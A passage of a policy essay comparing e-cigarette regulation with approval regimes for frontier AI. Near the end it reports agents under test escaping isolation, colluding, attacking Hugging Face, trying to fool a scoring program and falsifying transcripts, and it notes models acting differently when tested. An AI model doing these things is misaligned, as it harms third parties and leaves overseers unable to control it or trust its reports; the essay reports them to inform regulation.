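Makers of nicotine liquids had to switch suppliers to escape the 2009 definition, but a computing threshold can fail without anyone trying to avoid it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training computation, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes. If, to use invented numbers, a dangerous model takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today and the requirement halves every year, a developer could train one in two years without crossing the threshold. A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer in use, which adds nothing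 to the training total.

A threshold based on capability would follow the danger more closely than one based on computing power, but the regulator can't know whether a model meets it until the model has been tested. The regulator could use both. Developers who used more than a fairly low level of computing power would have to notify the regulator and run tests, and the results would determine whether the model needed approval. The regulator would also need the power to change the computing level by rule, and a deadline for doing so. Congress gave the FDA a similar power over tobacco products in 2009 without a deadline, and the agency took seven years to use it for e-cigarettes.

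The law must also define what counts as a new model. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a model with nearly the same properties as an existing one might not count. This resembles substantial equivalence, which mostly helped cigarette makers, and in AI it would help companies that already had an approved model. Because further training can change a model's risks, the exemption should depend on repeating the safety tests rather than on similarity of design.

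### Models already released

Exempting every model already on the market would resemble the 2007 cut-off date but would probably do less harm. The exempted cigarettes were more dangerous than the e-cigarettes that had to apply, whereas older AI models are usually weaker than newer ones. Customers also switch to newer models quickly, so the exemption would soon lose most of its commercial value. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because people can keep improving them for years.

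Tolerating sales during a review is a much closer parallel, and in AI it could make the approval requirement meaningless. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and an upgraded version 84 days later. If a law let a model stay on sale during a 180-day review, the company could replace it before the regulator decided, then apply again for the replacement. E-cigarette makers benefited from tolerance because the FDA was late, but an AI developer could sell one unreviewed model after another even if the regulator met every deadline.

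### A danger limit or a balance of benefits

The FDA has to weigh the benefits of e-cigarettes to adult smokers against the risks to young people. Under most proposals for frontier AI, regulators would assess something narrower, such as whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. A regulator can set a limit on that ability without estimating the model's benefits, which removes much of the discretion that made e-cigarette decisions unpredictable.

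*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that any safety evaluation must count the benefits lost through delay, such as faster diagnoses and better-protected hospitals. The argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where the same ability serves attackers and defenders. Anthropic says that its models have helped defenders secure critical software. A flat limit on models' ability to find software flaws would also deny defenders that help.

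Anthropic has dealt with this by selling one model in two forms. Fable is generally available with safeguards, while Mythos goes to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity. The arrangement depends on controls that work in ordinary use, as the age lock on Glas's fruit-flavored pods must. A regulator should publish more of its evidence on whether such controls work than the FDA did for Glas.

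Measurement is harder for AI than for e-cigarettes. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal described how it would override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors it relied on. Models can also often detect when they are being tested, and they may behave differently as a result without their developers knowing. "Light" cigarettes also did better in tests than in use, but that was because of how people smoked them, which researchers could study.

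Bates says that officials fear approving something harmful more than refusing something useful, because the public sees only the first kind of mistake. An AI regulator would probably have the same bias. The bias would be easier to defend for a model that might cause a catastrophe than for a mango-flavored e-cigarette, but it would still be a poor reason to hold back a model that had passed its tests.

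### Review times and release intervals

An AI regulator would receive far fewer applications than the millions the FDA received for e-cigarettes, but it would have far less time for each one, because developers replace their best models within months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and Fable 5 on 9 June, then released Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps averaged 72 days.

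The next table shows how many releases would fit into each period at that pace, and when each period would end if it began the day Fable 5 came out.

| Period | Days | Releases at one every 72 days | End date for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 | 0.2 | 23 June 2026 |
| Amodei's proposed wait, minimum | 60 | 0.8 | 8 August 2026 |
| Amodei's proposed wait, maximum | 90 | 1.3 | 7 September 2026 |
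| FDA's statutory limit | 180 | 2.5 | 6 December 2026 |
| FDA's average, 2018 to 2025 | 507 | 7.0 | 29 October 2027 |

If the FDA had taken the full time the law allows to review Fable 5, the model would have reached the public four weeks after its second successor's actual release. At the FDA's average speed, it would have come out seven models late. Three release intervals from one company are a small sample, and developers would probably release fewer, larger upgrades if each one needed approval. But Anthropic is not unusually fast, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only 49 days apart.

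The 60-to-90-day wait would delay a company's own use of a new model in AI research, but not the model's public release. Anthropic's three release intervals all fall between 60 and 90 days. If Anthropic finished models at the pace it released them, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers at least one model behind.

A long review would not necessarily make new models arrive less often, since several could be under review at once. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each produced a major model every 72 days, the regulator would receive about 30 a year. It would have 15 under review at any time if each review took 180 days, and 42 if each took 507. A competent agency could manage either number. The total would rise quickly if the law counted every variant separately, as the FDA did with bottle sizes. Tech Jacks Solutions counts seven Anthropic models of various sizes in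 the 197 days to 9 June.

Reviewers could save time by testing intermediate versions of a model during training, so that the final review covered only what had changed. They would need to be in place before training began. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government cannot build technical expertise in days or even months, and should therefore start before it needs strong powers. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorize $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The FDA committed more than that to tobacco enforcement in fiscal year 2025, so funding on that scale does not guarantee effective oversight, though the AI center would have far fewer companies to watch.

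### Evidence demands that come late

Makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids learned from the FDA's refusals that they needed to compare their products with tobacco-flavored ones. Anthropic had a worse surprise on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred it from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, three days after the model came out. In practice, Bullock explains, the company had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that access later returned. The e-cigarette companies at least knew from a statute that they needed permission, and they could appeal a refusal in court.

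The Cato Institute cites the episode as a sign that an AI version of the FDA would punish companies that politicians dislike, and considers the risk especially high for a product people use to express themselves. In the e-cigarette case, a senior official at first blocked the Glas authorization, which gives this worry some support. But the government restricted Fable without an approval law. A statute that required written reasons and allowed appeals would make retaliation harder to hide.

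AI tests will have to change more often than tobacco tests, because each generation of models may have abilities that the old tests miss. Notice-and-comment rulemaking is too slow for that. The deeming rule took two years from proposal to publication, enough time for ten releases at Anthropic's pace. A regulator could use rulemaking to set the list of risks and the level of evidence it requires, then publish the individual tests as guidance. A new test would normally apply only to models whose training began after the test was published, with an exception for urgent dangers. Unlike the makers of flavored liquids, AI developers would then know most of the requirements before spending money on training.

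### Downloadable Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are partly comparable to the illegal disposable e-cigarettes from Shenzhen. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's help. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use these models. The committees' Republican chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Elf Bar likewise returned under a new name, EB Design.

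Airbnb already runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, also use Chinese models. The committees do not appear to accuse any of the three of breaking a law. Airbnb runs its versions on computers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Customs officers therefore have no shipment to stop, and a regulator could not pressure the developer by cutting off its American income.

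Enforcement would still be easier against a large company like Airbnb, which answers letters from Congress, than against an importer that changes its name after every seizure. A regulator could require big users and cloud providers to record which models they run and to stop using any it had refused to approve. That would work for companies that use models for customer support, but not for criminals. The committees report that an attacker breached several South Korean banks within days in September and October, using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They also say that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

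This limits what refusing an American model can achieve. In September an American developer judged Zhipu's model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks, five months after Anthropic had decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. That developer competes with Zhipu, but the government's standards institute also called the model the most capable open-weight one yet at cyber tasks. If the comparison is right, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months to prepare, and a 180-day review would have taken longer than that. The lead may be longer for other dangers, and even five months can be valuable if defenders use the time.

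Companies adopted Chinese models when the United States had no approval requirement, so approval did not cause the shift. The committees attribute it to low prices, easy customization and the lack of a competitive American open-weight model. An expensive approval process could strengthen all three reasons, just as slow FDA reviews left illegal vapes with little legal competition in fruit flavors. But *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing the models later would take years and cost billions of dollars. The committees base this warning on the removal of Huawei equipment from phone networks, which may be a poor guide because a company can often replace software more cheaply than a cell tower.

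States filled some of the gap in vape enforcement by publishing lists of permitted products. The draft federal AI bill would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how weaker federal rules once overrode stronger state action on tobacco. Congress could avoid repeating this by overriding only the state rules that the federal system actually replaces.

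### Safety claims

Tobacco companies need the FDA's permission to say that a product is less harmful. AI developers publish their own safety plans and test results, and the more common problem is that they disclose too little. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but Bullock notes that xAI complies with a framework that describes its precautions in little detail. Illinois requires audits, but developers will choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

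Requiring permission for every truthful claim would make this worse. A regulator could instead specify what the published results must include and have an independent party check them. The modified risk system does support one further step, testing whether readers understand the claim. Customers may take "passed government tests" to mean that a model is safe for any purpose, when the tests covered only a few catastrophic risks.

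### Would approval entrench the leading laboratories?

Small e-liquid makers could not spread the cost of studies over enough sales. This problem is much smaller for frontier AI developers, because a company with enough money to train a frontier model can also afford to test it. The highest estimate for an e-cigarette application, $13 million, is 1.3 percent of the $1 billion in annual research spending that would bring a developer under Anthropic's framework.

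Approval could still favor the leaders in other ways. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) asks whether the licensing that Microsoft lobbied for would bring more scrutiny or protect established companies. Those companies would already know the reviewers and have an approved model to sell while a newcomer waited. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work better in an industry with few firms, which are easier to observe, so an agency could come to prefer a concentrated market.

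An approval requirement would put open-weight developers most at risk. If approval required a company to monitor its users or withdraw a faulty model, no American firm could lawfully publish the weights of a frontier model, but Chinese firms would continue to publish theirs. Bates recommends replacing product-by-product authorization of vapes with published standards and notification, as in the European Union. That approach suits all but the most dangerous AI models, including most open-weight ones. For the most dangerous models, Congress could fund a public testing service so that new companies would not have to build their own.

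### Differences that could reverse a lesson

Several lessons from e-cigarettes favor flexibility, such as approving a product on moderate evidence and withdrawing it if the results disappoint. Whether this works for AI depends on how the developer releases the model. If customers can use it only through the developer's servers, the developer can shut off access much faster than stores can clear e-cigarettes from their shelves. Once people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them. When the FDA refused Juul's products, a court suspended the order within a day and the products stayed on sale for three years. If a court suspended the refusal of an open-weight model, even for a day, people could copy the weights and make the release permanent. Publishing weights should therefore require stronger evidence than offering access through a server, and a refusal should stay in force while a court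 hears the appeal.

An illegal vape mainly harms the person who uses it, so a regulator that removed 95 percent of such vapes would have done very well. If 30 frontier models a year needed approval and 95 percent complied, one or two would still escape review, and a single model that helped someone start an epidemic could harm millions of people who had never used it. This is a reason to concentrate enforcement on a few very capable models and accept imperfect compliance elsewhere.

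Large training runs are detectable, so officials are also better able to monitor frontier developers than they were to find vapes in parcels. An AI regulator could learn of a model before it exists, whereas the FDA often discovered e-cigarettes when they were already in shops. But monitoring data centers does little to reveal people who run copies of a finished model.

The largest difference is that an AI model can do damage before anyone sells it, while an e-cigarette in a laboratory harms nobody outside. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one used only internally. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged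 more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to complete, and they were looking for ways to fool the scoring program.

Approval before release would not have prevented this. It might have made such an incident more likely, because a developer has to run dangerous tests to show that a model is safe. The rules would have to start earlier, by requiring containment during training and testing, and perhaps a license for the data center. Carpenter and Ezell mention data center licensing as one possible place for an approval requirement.

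The incident also gives a regulator reason to doubt agents' transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run different commands. Its investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the rest, and they were at OpenAI by invitation for a total of six days. A regulator would need a legal right of entry and its own secure records of each test. The FDA had a milder version of this problem when its inspectors could not verify parts of Juul's largest clinical study.

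### The comparison by task

| Task | What happened with e-cigarettes | Closest AI counterpart | Strength of comparison | Design choice it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the product | Makers switched to synthetic nicotine and then to analogues | Developers reach the same capability with less computing | Strong | Let computing power trigger tests and capability trigger approval |
| Existing products | Unreviewed products stayed on sale for years | A developer sells a model during review, then replaces it | Strong for pending models, weak for old ones | Allow no release during review, but keep the review short |
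| Setting the standard | The FDA balanced adults against young people without publishing its weights | Limits on a few dangerous abilities | Moderate | Publish the limits and the evidence that safeguards work |
| Reviewing applications | Millions arrived, and the average review took 507 days | A few dozen models a year, each soon replaced | Weak on volume, strong on delay | Begin review during training |
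| Refusing applications | Companies learned of the required evidence too late | The government restricted Fable 5 three days after release | Moderate | Publish tests before training starts and give written reasons |
| Policing the market | Over two-thirds of sales in ordinary shops were illegal | American companies build on downloadable Chinese models | Strong on foreign supply, weak on border seizures | Put duties on large users and cloud providers |
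| Approving safety claims | Makers could not state lower risks without an order | Developers publish vague or unchecked safety results | Weak | Set minimum disclosures and check them independently |
| Keeping the market open | Five companies hold every authorization | A few laboratories lead, and open-weight developers may be unable to comply | Moderate | Use notification for less dangerous models and fund public testing |
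| Choosing when approval applies | The FDA's permission was needed only before sale | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing | Weak | Regulate training, testing and internal use as well as release |
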